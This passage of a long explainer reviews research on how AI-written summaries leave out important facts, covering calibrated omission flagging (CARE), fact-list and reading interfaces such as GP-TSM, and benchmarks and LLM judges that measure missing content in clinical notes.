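| No. | Sentence | Importance | Non-coverage | Flag if τ = 0.5, γ = 0.5 | Flag if τ = 0.5, γ = 0.3 |
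|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | You take apixaban | 0.4 | 1.0 | No | No |
| 5 | Stop apixaban after 21 March | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Take your blood pressure tablet | 1.0 | 0.0 | No | No |
| 8 | Home the same day if an adult can stay | 0.9 | 0.4 | No | Yes |
| 9 | The car park is behind the building | 0.1 | 1.0 | No | No |

To compare thresholds, Bedi and colleagues use the share of a document's omissions that have no flag. If *O* is the set of true omissions and *F* the set of flagged sentences, this loss is

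$$L=\frac{|O\setminus F|}{|O|}.$$

The top of the fraction counts the omissions that are not among the flagged sentences. A document without omissions has a loss of zero.

Suppose sentences 5 and 8 are the true omissions. With both thresholds at 0.5, CARE flags only sentence 5, so the loss is 1/2. Lowering γ to 0.3 adds sentence 8 and brings the loss to zero. If τ also fell to 0.3, CARE would flag sentence 4 as well, and the patient would have to read an extra sentence that isn't a true omission.

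### Setting the two thresholds together

Choosing thresholds requires documents whose omissions are already known. Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5, a larger model than the one that produces the scores, to label these documents. GPT-5 relied on a human-written summary of each document as a guide to what was important, much as Lin and colleagues learn importance from clinicians' past summaries.

CARE then works through a grid of 441 threshold pairs, starting with those that flag the most. For each pair, it calculates the average loss on the labelled documents and tests whether the true average could plausibly exceed a chosen limit, which was 15% in the main experiments. It stops at the first pair that fails. From the pairs that passed, it picks the one that flags the fewest sentences. This gives 95% confidence that, on new documents of the same kind, the average share of unflagged omissions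 will be at most 15%.

The test needs a minimum amount of data. Even if a pair of thresholds missed nothing in *n* documents, that record could be luck unless

$$0.85^{n}\le 0.05,$$

which requires at least 19 documents. With fewer, CARE flags the entire source. With more, it can safely use stricter thresholds. For consultations, it flagged about 34 sentences per document after calibration on 25 documents and about 17 after calibration on 75.

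The letter shows why setting the importance threshold first and adding the coverage threshold afterwards fails. With τ at 0.5 and no coverage threshold, CARE would flag sentences 5, 6 and 8, and the loss would be zero. Adding γ = 0.5 removes the flag from sentence 6, which the summary covers, but also from sentence 8, which leaves half the omissions unflagged. When Bedi and colleagues tried this shortcut, it left between 19% and 50% of omissions unflagged, depending on the type of document. Using importance alone keeps the loss under control but wastes the reader's time on sentences already in the summary. For consultations, it flagged 57% of the source, compared with 29% for the joint method.

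A hospital could change the 15% limit. Bedi and colleagues suggest a lower limit where an omission could do harm, such as in a medication plan after discharge, and a higher one where somebody will check the source anyway.

On all five types of medical text tested, the average loss stayed below the limit, between 2.0% and 10.4%. However, the guarantee depends on how good GPT-5's labels are, and clinicians disagree with those labels and with each other about what is important. Applying the guarantee to a different kind of document also requires new calibration.

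In one real consultation from the tests, a 58-year-old man with heart failure had become short of breath while playing tennis. The conversation had 38 turns, and according to GPT-5's labels, the summary omitted two important ones: the doctor's remark that the patient had no vision problems, and the reassurance that he was doing well after cataract surgery and the removal of a skin cancer. Neither omission looks especially dangerous. CARE flagged both, along with four turns that the summary already covered, so a reader could check six turns instead of 38.

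### How much flagged text there is to read

This consultation was an easy case. The *review workload*, the amount of flagged text a person must read to check a summary, was far higher for long documents.

| Material | Source sentences | Flagged sentences | Share flagged | Documents with an unflagged omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | 7.9 | 2.1 | 26% | 3% |
| Consultations | 52.0 | 15.2 | 29% | 12% |
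| Hospital stays | 115.3 | 71.4 | 62% | 63% |
| Biomedical articles | 169.3 | 122.4 | 72% | 56% |
| Full discharge records | 358.5 | 235.8 | 66% | 94% |

The last column shows the limits of a guarantee about averages. If 19 of a document's 20 omissions are flagged, the loss is only 5%, but the reader may still miss the one that matters. For the discharge records, a clinician would have to read about 236 flagged sentences, and in 94% of cases at least one omission would still be unflagged.

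Most flags are also false alarms. In the samples that clinicians checked, GPT-5 labeled about 3% of sentences in consultations and 15% in hospital stays as omissions. Given the flagging rates in the table, roughly one flag in ten is correct for consultations and a little over one in five for hospital stays.

CARE flags so many sentences because it has to act on weak evidence to stay under the limit. For hospital stays, the calibrated coverage threshold was so low that a sentence counted as covered only if all five ratings said it was fully covered. Stricter thresholds would give the reader fewer flags to check but miss more omissions. Bedi and colleagues tried a pair of thresholds chosen for the best balance between missed omissions and false alarms, without any guarantee. For hospital stays, this pair flagged 30 sentences instead of 71, but the average share of omissions left unflagged rose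 from 10% to 40%.

The method currently saves the most effort where the source is short enough to read in full anyway. An eight-sentence X-ray report hardly needs flags, and a reader who has to check 72% of a research article might as well read all of it. Consultations are the most promising of the five, since reading 15 sentences is much quicker than reading 52.

An interface could reduce the workload by showing each repeated passage only once. Doctors often copy text from one note to the next, and about 19% of the flagged sentences in the discharge records repeated something CARE had already flagged in the same record. The quality of the scoring model affects the workload even more. When Bedi and colleagues used a small model that could run on a hospital's own computers, CARE had to flag 84% of the sentences in consultations to stay under the same limit.

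Flagging possible omissions, instead of having the software add them to the summary, lets a person decide what to include and dismiss the wrong flags. With this many false alarms, adding everything automatically would ruin the summary. The summaries of hospital stays had about 17 sentences each, and the software would add material from 71 more.

### What three clinicians did with the flags

Bedi and colleagues also tested whether flags help people. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 documents, a mix of consultations and hospital stays. They read the source and the summary, highlighted source sentences they considered important but missing, and then edited the summary. The researchers randomly assigned each document to appear with flags (37 reviews) or without (38).

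With flags, clinicians noticed 79.0% of the omissions, compared with 50.4% without. Reviews took just over 11 minutes in both cases.

The 79.0% includes every omission that CARE flagged, whether or not the clinician reacted to it. In symbols, if *Y* is the set of sentences the clinician highlighted, the measure is

$$\frac{|O\cap (Y\cup F)|}{|O|}.$$

Without flags, *F* is empty, so only the clinician's own highlights count. Adding flags can raise the score even if the clinician ignores them all. The published averages make it possible to separate the flags' contribution from the clinician's.

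| Omissions | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted by the clinician only | 50.4% | 22.3% |
| Highlighted by the clinician and flagged by CARE | – | 38.0% |
| Flagged by CARE only | – | 18.7% |
| Neither | 49.6% | 21.0% |

The clinicians' own highlights therefore covered 60.3% of omissions when flags were shown and 50.4% when they weren't. This 9.9-point improvement is the fairer measure of how much the flags helped them, and it could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The other 18.7 points of the headline gain come from omissions that were flagged but not highlighted. The clinicians may have seen some of these and not bothered to highlight a sentence that was already blue. They may also have overlooked them or decided they didn't matter. The study didn't record whether they accepted or rejected each flag.

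Results varied among the three clinicians. One found about 70% of the omissions with or without flags. Another found 63% without flags and 76% with them, and the third went from 20% to 33%. Flags might help most when a reader would otherwise find little, but three people are too few to establish that.

There is no sign yet that better detection led to better summaries. GPT-5 checked 70 of the edited summaries for remaining omissions, and editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points in both groups. One clinician mentioned rewriting most summaries from scratch, in which case flags would make little difference. No clinician scored the edited summaries, so this comparison depends on the same model that originally labelled the omissions.

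Those labels covered much less than what the clinicians considered an omission. The clinicians highlighted about 33 sentences per review, but only 15% of their highlights matched GPT-5's list, compared with 18% of the flags. A clinician who ignored a flag or highlighted something else may have been right to do so.

Flags added no time in the study, but that may not hold for the calibrated version of CARE. The study used an earlier version, which showed an average of 25 flags per review. At the rates in the workload table, the calibrated version would show about 47 on the same mix of documents. All three clinicians also co-wrote the paper, so they were probably more patient with the tool than a busy colleague would be. Readers might come to depend on flags, though these three found 22.3% of the omissions in places CARE had not flagged.

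### Listing the missing facts

Flags on source passages help only people who open the source. An interface could instead show the missing facts beside the summary. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype that does this for lawyers. A deposition is a witness's sworn testimony before a trial. The prototype's nine transcripts average about 3,760 lines.

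A language model first extracts the key facts from the transcript as separate sentences, each with its page and line numbers. A model then marks each fact as fully present in the summary, partly present or missing. If a fact is partly present, the model explains which part is missing. The lawyer can click a fact to jump to the testimony behind it, and decides whether to add the fact to the summary.

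The partial category is useful when a summary keeps a statement but drops its qualifier. For the hospital letter, such a list would mark the promise of going home the same day as partly present, with a note that the summary doesn't mention the adult who must stay overnight.

The prototype can also compare two summaries of the same deposition, such as a brief overview and a longer version for detailed work. It highlights shared facts in green, facts found only in the first summary in blue, and facts found only in the second in yellow. It also lists facts missing from both as possible additions, since comparing the two summaries alone would not reveal them.

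The interface can report a fact as missing only if the model extracted it from the transcript, and a lawyer may mistake an incomplete list of facts for a complete one. A thorough list for a long deposition could run to hundreds of facts, most of which any reasonable summary would leave out. The prototype does not rank the facts. Farzi and colleagues would like lawyers to be able to add their own facts and label some as vital, which would turn the list into a checklist. They describe the prototype as a demonstration and report no test with lawyers.

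### Naming a topic that nobody mentioned

A summary can also include a note about something missing, so the reader needs neither the source nor a list. *DiSCo* (Fainman, Ben Shoshan and colleagues, 2026) develops this method for hotel reviews. Its example is a Greek beach resort with hundreds of reviews, whose summary praises the staff, the beds and the breakfast. Neither the summary nor the reviews mention the beach. A traveller could easily overlook this, although guests at most other beach resorts mention it.

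DiSCo detects such gaps by comparing a hotel with others of the same kind. A language model goes through the reviews and tags each comment with one of 138 topics, such as breakfast quality or closeness to the beach, and with whether it is positive, negative or neutral. The software adds up the tags for all beach resorts in the data to see what guests usually discuss. It then measures how far the individual hotel departs from that pattern, using a statistic called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If a topic's share of comments is *p* at this hotel and *q* at hotels of its kind, the topic contributes

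$$\frac{1}{2}\left(p\log_2\frac{p}{m}+q\log_2\frac{q}{m}\right),\qquad m=\frac{p+q}{2}.$$

For a topic that nobody mentions, *p* is zero and the contribution is *q*/2, so a topic's absence counts for more when the topic is common elsewhere. If closeness to the beach accounts for 12% of comments at beach resorts in general and none at this one, it contributes 0.06. That is almost eight times the contribution of breakfast, which is about 0.008 if breakfast accounts for 15% of comments here and 8% elsewhere.

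DiSCo then gives a language model three groups of seven topics (the most frequent, the unusually frequent and the unexpectedly rare or absent) with excerpts from the reviews. The model writes a paragraph of up to 120 words, with instructions to name the comparison and interpret the gap. One sample sentence says that guests don't mention friendly staff, although guests at similar hotels nearby often praise the staff. Another treats the lack of comments about noise on a busy street as a sign of good soundproofing.

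### What travellers thought of it

Fainman and colleagues asked 270 people to compare ordinary AI summaries with DiSCo summaries of the same accommodation. On a five-point scale, participants rated the DiSCo summaries higher for detail (4.23 vs. 3.60), helpfulness (4.25 vs. 3.94) and support for a decision (4.25 vs. 4.06), but lower for ease of understanding (4.04 vs. 4.57).

Despite those benefits, only 156 of the 270 preferred the DiSCo version, and the results differed by type of accommodation.

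| Accommodation | Gain in detail | Loss in ease | Preferred DiSCo | Familiar with this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ski resorts | 0.39 | 0.20 | 70% | 25% |
| Beach resorts | 0.63 | 0.60 | 50% | 82% |
| City-centre hotels | 0.87 | 0.77 | 53% | 76% |

The ski summaries were the only ones with a clear majority. They also had the smallest loss in readability, which may be the whole explanation. But familiarity could matter too. People who rarely ski may not know what to expect from a ski resort, so a summary that tells them is more useful. That would fit the finding that experts notice gaps without help. The study covered only three types of accommodation, too few to separate the two explanations.

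The study also can't show how much of the effect came from the missing topics. The ordinary summaries drew only on the most frequent topics, while the DiSCo summaries also covered those that came up unusually often, so participants may simply have liked getting more information. Many of their comments were about detail and balance, and one who preferred the ordinary version was glad it didn't go on about other places. A fairer test would add the same amount of text to both summaries and mention absences in only one.

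The study measured only opinions. Nobody booked a room, and Fainman and colleagues did not check whether DiSCo summaries led people to hotels that suited them better. People can find a text helpful for a decision without making a better decision.

Silence is also hard to interpret. Guests may not mention a beach because it is far away or because everyone takes it for granted. Fainman and colleagues list other possible reasons, including few reviews, cultural habits and moderation by the website, and they advise treating a reported absence as a reason to look further. Their own prompt goes beyond that advice by offering soundproofing as an explanation for silence about noise. Readers may also infer too much. One participant said that a summary made it clear there was no elevator. If the summary had reported only that guests didn't mention one, the participant had treated a lack of comments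 as proof that the building had none.

Fainman and colleagues suggest limiting the extra reading by showing a short summary first and revealing the comparison when the reader clicks or hovers. This would keep the text easy to read but would again hide the omission from anyone who doesn't click or hover.

DiSCo's main limitation in addressing omissions is that it looks for gaps in the reviews, not in the summary. If 40 guests complained about noise, DiSCo would register noise as a common topic at that hotel and pass it to the model. The model could still leave noise out of the summary, and DiSCo would not detect the omission. CARE can flag only sentences in the source, so it can't flag information that the source itself lacks.

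The hospital letter example has both kinds of gap. CARE could flag the instruction to stop taking apixaban, which the summary dropped. It could not help with when to start again, because the letter gives no restart date. Comparing the letter with others sent to patients on blood thinners could show that most include one, and the summary could then note for the patient that it is missing here. Fainman and colleagues think their method would work wherever readers have stable expectations and there are enough similar documents to compare, but they have tested it only on accommodation.

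## The case for keeping the source text in view

Designers use claim links and omission flags to repair a summary after a model has written it. Glassman and colleagues would prefer to keep the source in view rather than replace it with a summary. A model that summarises a document makes many choices about what to keep, and the reader sees only what it kept. They compare this to a spam filter, where the user sees and deletes any junk mail that gets through but has no reason to look for a real message that the filter hid.

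Better models probably won't stop summaries from leaving out details that matter to a particular reader, because software can't observe much of what makes a detail important to that person. A summary of a criminal case might leave out a detail that one judge considers crucial for understanding the offence. A second model could look for such omissions, but the reader would then have to check its choices too.

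### Notice, judge and recover

Glassman and colleagues call an interface *AI-resilient* if it helps people cope with AI choices that are wrong, or wrong for them. It has to let the user do three things:

1. Notice that the software has made a choice, without having to go looking for it.
2. Judge the choice, with enough context to form an independent opinion.
3. Recover from the choice by easily rejecting or correcting it.

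Earlier design guidelines recommended making AI output easy to dismiss or correct. That doesn't help someone who never notices the problem.

Glassman once searched Google for the daily dose of folate in pregnancy and got two answers, from different websites, that differed by a factor of ten. She opened both pages because of the mismatch and learned that the higher dose was only for pregnancies with a higher risk of neural tube defects. Google had shown the higher figure without that condition, and she noticed the omission because the two answers were next to each other. Either answer alone would have looked complete, as the misleading answer about twins did.

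A summary on its own meets none of the three requirements.

### How GP-TSM fades a text

The group's alternative is grammar-preserving text saliency modulation (GP-TSM), which Gu, Arawjo and colleagues (2024), in *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents*, developed and tested. It keeps every word of the source on the page but shows the less important ones in lighter shades of grey. The software handles one paragraph at a time:

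1. It asks GPT-4 eight times to delete words or phrases that add little to the meaning, without adding or changing any, and to keep the paragraph readable.
2. It undoes any rewording, so that each of the eight versions contains only words from the original.
3. It scores each version on how well it preserves the meaning, how close it comes to 85% of the previous length, how little GPT-4 reworded it, and whether it is grammatical. It keeps the version with the highest average score.
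4. It repeats the process on that shorter version and stops when none of the eight responses deletes anything.

Words deleted in the first round appear in the lightest grey, and words deleted later appear darker. Words that are never deleted stay black. Even the lightest grey is meant to be legible.

Gu and colleagues had GPT-4 process one paragraph at a time because it could cut little from a single sentence. If given a whole document, it could have faded entire topics, and readers would be more likely to object to that.

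Sentence 8 of the invented hospital letter might lose words like this:

| Round | What remains | Deleted words | Shade of deleted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | You can go home the same day if an adult can stay with you overnight. | – | – |
| 1 | You can go home the same day if an adult can stay with you. | overnight | Light grey |
| 2 | You can go home the same day. | if an adult can stay with you | Dark grey |

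With bold type for black, ordinary type for dark grey and italics for light grey, the patient would see:

> **You can go home the same day** if an adult can stay with you *overnight*.

The black words match the sentence in the AI summary exactly. The model has again wrongly treated the condition as unimportant, but this time the patient can see it. GP-TSM sometimes fades whole sentences, so it could also fade the instruction to stop taking apixaban, which the summary omitted, but the instruction would still be on the page.

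### What readers gained

Gu and colleagues tested GP-TSM on 18 people recruited through university mailing lists, all but one of them under 35. Each person read three passages of about 450 words from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, and answered four comprehension questions on each. They read one passage with GP-TSM, one as plain text and one with a simpler method that faded common words. Both methods faded a similar share of the words, so any difference between them should come from which words they faded.

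| | GP-TSM | Fading by word frequency | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension compared with plain text | Better (p = 0.021) | Worse (p = 0.045) | – |
| Average time | 8.1 min | 9.5 min | 9.3 min |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 3.98 | 5.21 | 5.13 |
| "I could recognize the key points" (1 to 7) | 6.16 | 5.12 | 5.23 |
| Would like to use it in future (1 to 7) | 5.8 | 3.3 | 4.7 |

People finished about 12% sooner with GP-TSM than with plain text and answered more questions correctly. Fading words based on their frequency gave poor results, which shows that fading the wrong words can be worse than not fading any.

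Participants also compared GP-TSM with a version that didn't have to keep the black words grammatical. Fifteen of the 18 noticed a difference, and all 15 preferred GP-TSM.

The experiment is good evidence that GP-TSM can help people read a short, difficult text, but much weaker evidence about omissions. Nobody read an AI summary, so the results can't show how much more GP-TSM readers would notice than summary readers, or how much longer they would take. Gu and colleagues also did not test whether people noticed an important detail in grey. Their main evidence that readers can spot when GP-TSM greys out the wrong words is one participant's complaint that it sometimes greyed out transition words, which made the logic harder to follow. A direct test would compare how many people noticed a crucial condition when GP-TSM greyed it out, when it appeared in plain text, and when a summary left it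 out.

An earlier study, with 18 other people, included a version of GP-TSM with a slider that hid the fainter words. A person had checked and corrected GPT-4's cuts for this study. Readers with the slider answered about 0.75 more questions correctly, out of four, than those with plain text. Readers with ordinary GP-TSM answered about 0.5 more correctly, which could be due to chance, but they were significantly faster than with plain text. Gu and colleagues dropped the slider, partly because readers can't notice a bad cut if the words are hidden. In the later study, two participants asked for a way to adjust the fading or hide the grey words.

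### Summaries that open section by section

Other designs condense the text but keep its structure visible. *TreeReader* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a scientific paper as a tree of sections and paragraphs. The reader first sees a short summary of each part and can open it for more detail, down to the original text. Each paragraph's summary has two to five key points totaling at most 70 words, and hovering at the end of a point shows the source passage.

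The tree can reveal some omissions. If a paper has a section on side effects, the reader can see that it exists even when the summary barely mentions it. Smaller omissions remain hidden until the reader opens the paragraph. They can also carry over into higher-level summaries, because the model writes each section's summary from the key points of the parts below it. If a paragraph's key points omit a condition, the model isn't given that condition when it summarises the section.

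Five computer science researchers each read one paper with TreeReader and another in a PDF reader. They had five minutes to skim each paper and up to 25 minutes to answer eight questions about it. On average, they said information was easier to find with TreeReader, but they did not rate their own performance any higher, and some had trouble finding specific details. The study excluded keyword search, which people normally have in a PDF reader. Five people are too few to settle whether TreeReader helps, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether it helped anyone find an omission.

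### An outline of what the summary used

*Papers-to-Posts* (Radensky, Weld and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for people who write summaries, in this case researchers turning their own papers into blog posts. A model condenses each paragraph of the paper into one to three bullet points, which together form an outline. It then selects ten points for each of the post's four sections and writes a draft. The outline shows which points the model selected, and the writer can change the selection and regenerate the section.

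In a laboratory study, 20 researchers each wrote one post with Papers-to-Posts and another with a simpler tool that provided an AI draft and a box for instructions. They were more satisfied with the posts they wrote using the Papers-to-Posts outline (median 6 out of 7, compared with 5), and 14 were more satisfied with the content. All 20 changed the model's selection of content. When using the simpler tool, they seem to have focused on improving what was already in the draft, as we would expect from omission neglect.

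The advantage in satisfaction disappeared when 26 people wrote 37 posts in their own time. Radensky and colleagues suggest that people without a deadline could get a good result with either tool.

The outline did little to convince writers that their posts included everything essential. In the laboratory, median confidence was 6 with the outline and 5 without it, and in the second study it was 5 with either tool. People who can see what they are leaving out have good reason to be less confident, so this isn't necessarily a failure. But nobody checked the finished posts for omissions. All the writers also knew their papers well, so an outline might work differently for someone summarising an unfamiliar document. Even with that knowledge, two writers felt overwhelmed by the number of points, and one called the outline "really bloated and hard to navigate".

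### Judges and lawyers

Legal reading is one of the strongest cases for keeping the original text, because replacing "shall" with "will" can change what a sentence requires. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman discuss Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge who asked chatbots whether "landscaping" could include an in-ground trampoline. They mainly object that a chat window gives one answer and hides how much the answers vary. When they repeated the judge's questions after Google had replaced its Bard chatbot with Gemini, Gemini's answers supported a different conclusion.

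Nielsen and colleagues suggest tools such as GP-TSM to help judges and clerks read court papers themselves. If the model can't separate a passage's main point from its details, GP-TSM leaves all the text black, so the reader loses some time but no information. Nielsen and colleagues also report that AI-assisted displays helped people complete reading tasks up to 30% faster in some experiments. The saving in GP-TSM's main test was only 12%, so the higher figure presumably comes from the other experiment they cite, which was about legal work.

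Legal professionals reacted mostly favorably to a demonstration of GP-TSM, a tool that fades parts of a text. Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) interviewed 22 of them for *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, and 15 said they often or very often skim long documents. Many expected GP-TSM to speed up a first reading. Some wanted to know what determined which text it faded, and one thought it might be hard to read in longer documents. These are first impressions, because only the first participant tried the tool directly and the examples were research papers, not legal texts.

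One lawyer praised GP-TSM for "basically sparing me from doing the first reading", but the comment also suggests that some people would treat the black words as a summary.

### Readers can skip the grey words

Someone who reads only the black words in the hospital letter will still believe that they can go home alone. Keeping those words grammatical may make this mistake more likely, because "You can go home the same day" is a complete sentence and nothing in it prompts the patient to look at the grey words. One participant preferred GP-TSM because they could skip the grey words completely, but had to read some of them in the ungrammatical version. A version for medical or legal documents could always keep conditions beginning with "if" or "unless" in black, but Gu and colleagues did not test this.

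Glassman and colleagues accept that people can overlook what is in front of them. They mention the experiment in which people concentrating on a ball game didn't see someone in a gorilla suit. They also note that programmers may accept an AI's suggested code without much thought, even though they can see all of it. *From Tokens to Structure* (2026), a study of how people look at code as it appears on screen, cites evidence that learners may skim AI answers and wrongly think they understand them. Nielsen and colleagues say that GP-TSM can't guarantee that inattentive readers will understand a text correctly.

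The best argument for keeping the source text in view is that checking it takes almost no effort. People rarely click through to a source, but with GP-TSM they only have to look at the words it shows in grey. Many of Gu and colleagues' participants described reading the black words first and then going back to the grey ones for detail. However, they had to answer comprehension questions, which gave them a reason to go back that a patient reading a hospital letter wouldn't have.

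### The price in reading time

A 50-page report with 500 words per page takes 100 minutes to read at 250 words per minute. If GP-TSM cut reading time by 12%, as it did with the short passages, the report would take 88 minutes, compared with two minutes for a one-page summary.

The rule for deciding when to open a source (*p* · *q* · *L* > *c*) also applies here, with the extra reading time as the cost *c*. If there is a 5% chance that the summary omitted something important, and the reader would be sure to notice it in the faded text, the extra 86 minutes are worth it only if missing it would cost

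$$L > \frac{86}{0.05 \times 1} = 1720 \text{ minutes} \approx 29 \text{ hours}.$$

If the reader has a 50% chance of noticing the omission, the threshold doubles to about 57 hours. A lawyer reviewing a major contract could easily have that much at stake, but most people catching up on a routine report do not.

Reading only the black words would save less time than one might expect. Each round aims to keep 85% of the previous version, so five rounds would leave about

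$$0.85^5 \approx 44\%$$

of the text. That is still 22 pages, or 44 minutes of reading, and the reader would lose the protection that the grey words provide.

Glassman and colleagues acknowledge that the extra context makes an interface more demanding and that too much friction will lead people to stop using it. They argue that users may accept the effort, or even want it, when the stakes are high.

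### Very long documents and large collections

Fading can't make a very long document short. Some of the lawyers in Swoopes and colleagues' study deal with documents of hundreds or thousands of pages, and a common complaint was that the relevant parts are hard to find. GP-TSM processes each paragraph separately, so it doesn't show readers which chapters to read.

The same research group has built AbstractExplorer for collections of documents. It shows original sentences from many scientific abstracts, highlights them by role and lines up similar ones for comparison. This should make it easier to notice when one abstract lacks a detail that most include. But *Open Response Explorer* (2026) describes AbstractExplorer as a tool for texts with a similar structure, and it is hard to see how it would line up a folder of emails, contracts and meeting notes.

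Lei (2025), in *Escaping the Delphic Trap*, also wants people to explore the differences within a collection instead of settling for an AI's synthesis of it. Lei proposes "AI Highlighters" for this purpose and observed 24 people using them in an early test meant to guide the design.

A reader with a thousand-page file could use section summaries like TreeReader's to choose which sections to read, then read them with GP-TSM. But the reader would again depend on summaries, and might skip a section because its summary left out the crucial fact.

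## The case for having software find omissions first

A thousand-page file is too long to read in full, even with the less important words in grey, but software can process every page. Supporters of automatic checking want a second system to compare each summary with its source and find the omissions, so that readers don't have to. The system could report each missing fact to the reader or add it to the summary. The main obstacle is that LLMs have been surprisingly bad at noticing what a text leaves out.

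### Models notice added text more easily than missing text

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. An ordinary file-comparison program can do this perfectly, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of only 71.2%, where 100% means listing every missing line and nothing else.

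Models found added lines much more easily than missing ones. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems, all three models they tested scored about 99%. When they removed lines instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 74%, Llama 4 Maverick 33% and GPT-4.1-mini 30%.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on particular earlier words as it writes. A deleted line leaves no words to draw on. When the researchers put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation. The markers don't help in practice, because placing them requires already knowing where the gaps are.

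A newer Claude model has nearly solved the simpler versions of this test. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing AI tests, reports that the model scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers, after the researchers split the work into smaller batches and reran those that failed a check. On code changes it scored 23% or 45%, depending on the prompt. It found more than 92% of the missing lines with either prompt, but it also listed many that weren't missing, giving 13 or 26 lines per example when fewer than four were missing.

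The first comparison may have been unfair because Harry Potter lines stand out in a poem. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead inserted lines that suited the document. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku found almost all the lines added to code but were still far from perfect at finding removed ones.

Summaries are a harder test than any of these. A summary rewords its source, so a model can't find omissions just by comparing lines. It also has to judge which missing facts matter.

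### How LLM judges did on clinical notes

Fox and colleagues tested this harder task on notes of medical consultations. They work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI output, and they designed one of the two methods they recommend. They have published the altered notes, the prompts and the judges' answers, so others can check the results.

To measure detection, they needed notes with a known omission. Clinicians' notes could not serve as the correct versions, because all 98 that they checked differed from the transcript in some important way. So they had a model list the facts in each transcript, then corrected the notes to match the list. From these they made 500 altered notes, 298 with one fact removed and 202 with something added or changed, and kept the correct version of each for comparison.

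They tried eight designs of LLM judge, which covered every combination of three choices:

- The judge looked only for unsupported statements, or for missing facts as well.
- It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10.
- The researchers asked it once, or eight times and combined the answers.

The main measure is how often a judge rated the altered note below the correct version. Ties count as half, so 0.5 is chance. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or changed content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

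In ordinary use there is no correct version to compare with, and the results were worse. The design that did best on omissions flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete notes, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Rewording the prompt helped only a little. Composo's own judge flagged 13.1% of notes with omissions when its prompt didn't mention omissions, and 25.6% when the prompt told it to report them. With either prompt, it also flagged 12.1% of complete notes. Fox and colleagues also used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. Its apparent improvements disappeared when they tested the new prompts on notes GEPA had not used.

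### Listing the facts first

Detection improved when the software stopped asking whether anything was missing. Fox and colleagues' pipeline turns that open question into a series of closed ones:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. This gives about 39 facts.
2. A model removes unsupported and repeated facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
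3. A model checks whether the note contains each fact, and looks again at any that seem to be absent.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The last step matters because averaging the answers would hide a single omission. A note that lacks one of 38 facts still has 97% of them. On notes kept back for testing, flagging by average coverage caught 7.6% of those with omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% from the same answers, with the same false alarm rate.

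Giving a judge a list of facts helps it find omissions, but having it check each fact separately helps more. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its result on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Checking each fact separately brought it to 0.79.

The single prompt puts the same procedure into one request. GEPA generated it in an early trial. Its central instruction is to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. The prompt was of little use at first because the researchers had not let the model reason before answering. Once they did, the model gave nearly all complete notes 10 out of 10, so the software could flag any note that scored lower.

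| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission caught | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission caught | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False alarm rate | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.05 |
| What the reader gets | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

The single prompt catches more and costs less, but a clinician who sees a score of 9 still has to search the transcript for the problem. The pipeline can report that the note leaves out the patient's allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic.

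The pipeline may have an unfair advantage on this benchmark, because the pipeline and the benchmark both start from a model's list of facts. Fox and colleagues reply that a simpler checker with entirely different prompts distinguished the notes about as well. Fox, a physician, also reviewed ten of the notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and sided with the pipeline on all ten. Fox didn't know which system had given which verdict, but had designed the study.

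### How many flagged notes are really flawed

How far to trust a flag depends on how common omissions are. If 30% of notes have one, and a detector has recall *r* and false alarm rate *f*, the share of flagged notes that are truly flawed is

$$\frac{0.3\,r}{0.3\,r+0.7\,f}.$$

For the pipeline, this is 0.0738/(0.0738 + 0.0189), or about 80%. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 notes, 300 of which have an omission.

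| | Best ordinary judge | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed notes flagged | 25 | 74 | 111 |
| Complete notes flagged | 46 | 19 | 43 |
| Share of flagged notes that are flawed | 35% | 80% | 72% |
| Flawed notes not flagged | 275 | 226 | 189 |
| Share of unflagged notes that are flawed | 30% | 25% | 22% |

A flag from either new method is worth acting on, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that a note is complete. It lowers the chance of an omission from 30% to 25% or 22%, depending on the method.

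The 80% is uncertain because it depends on only three false alarms among 112 complete notes. The 95% confidence interval for the pipeline's false alarm rate is 0.9% to 7.6%, which would put the share of flagged notes that are truly flawed anywhere from 92% down to 58%. That share also falls if omissions are rarer. At an omission rate of 15.4%, as in the researchers' own survey of three commercial scribes, the share would be 62% for the pipeline and 52% for the single prompt.

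In a tougher test, the researchers ran both methods on notes from those scribes, 87 with a verified omission and 174 in which reviewers had confirmed no error. The pipeline caught 51.7% of the flawed notes but also flagged 22.4% of the others. The single prompt caught 85.1% and flagged 44.2%. If 30% of all notes were flawed, only about half of the notes flagged by either method would be. Some of the false alarms may be genuine omissions, because the reviewers applied a strict standard. Real notes also tend to be less complete than the corrected notes used to set the thresholds.

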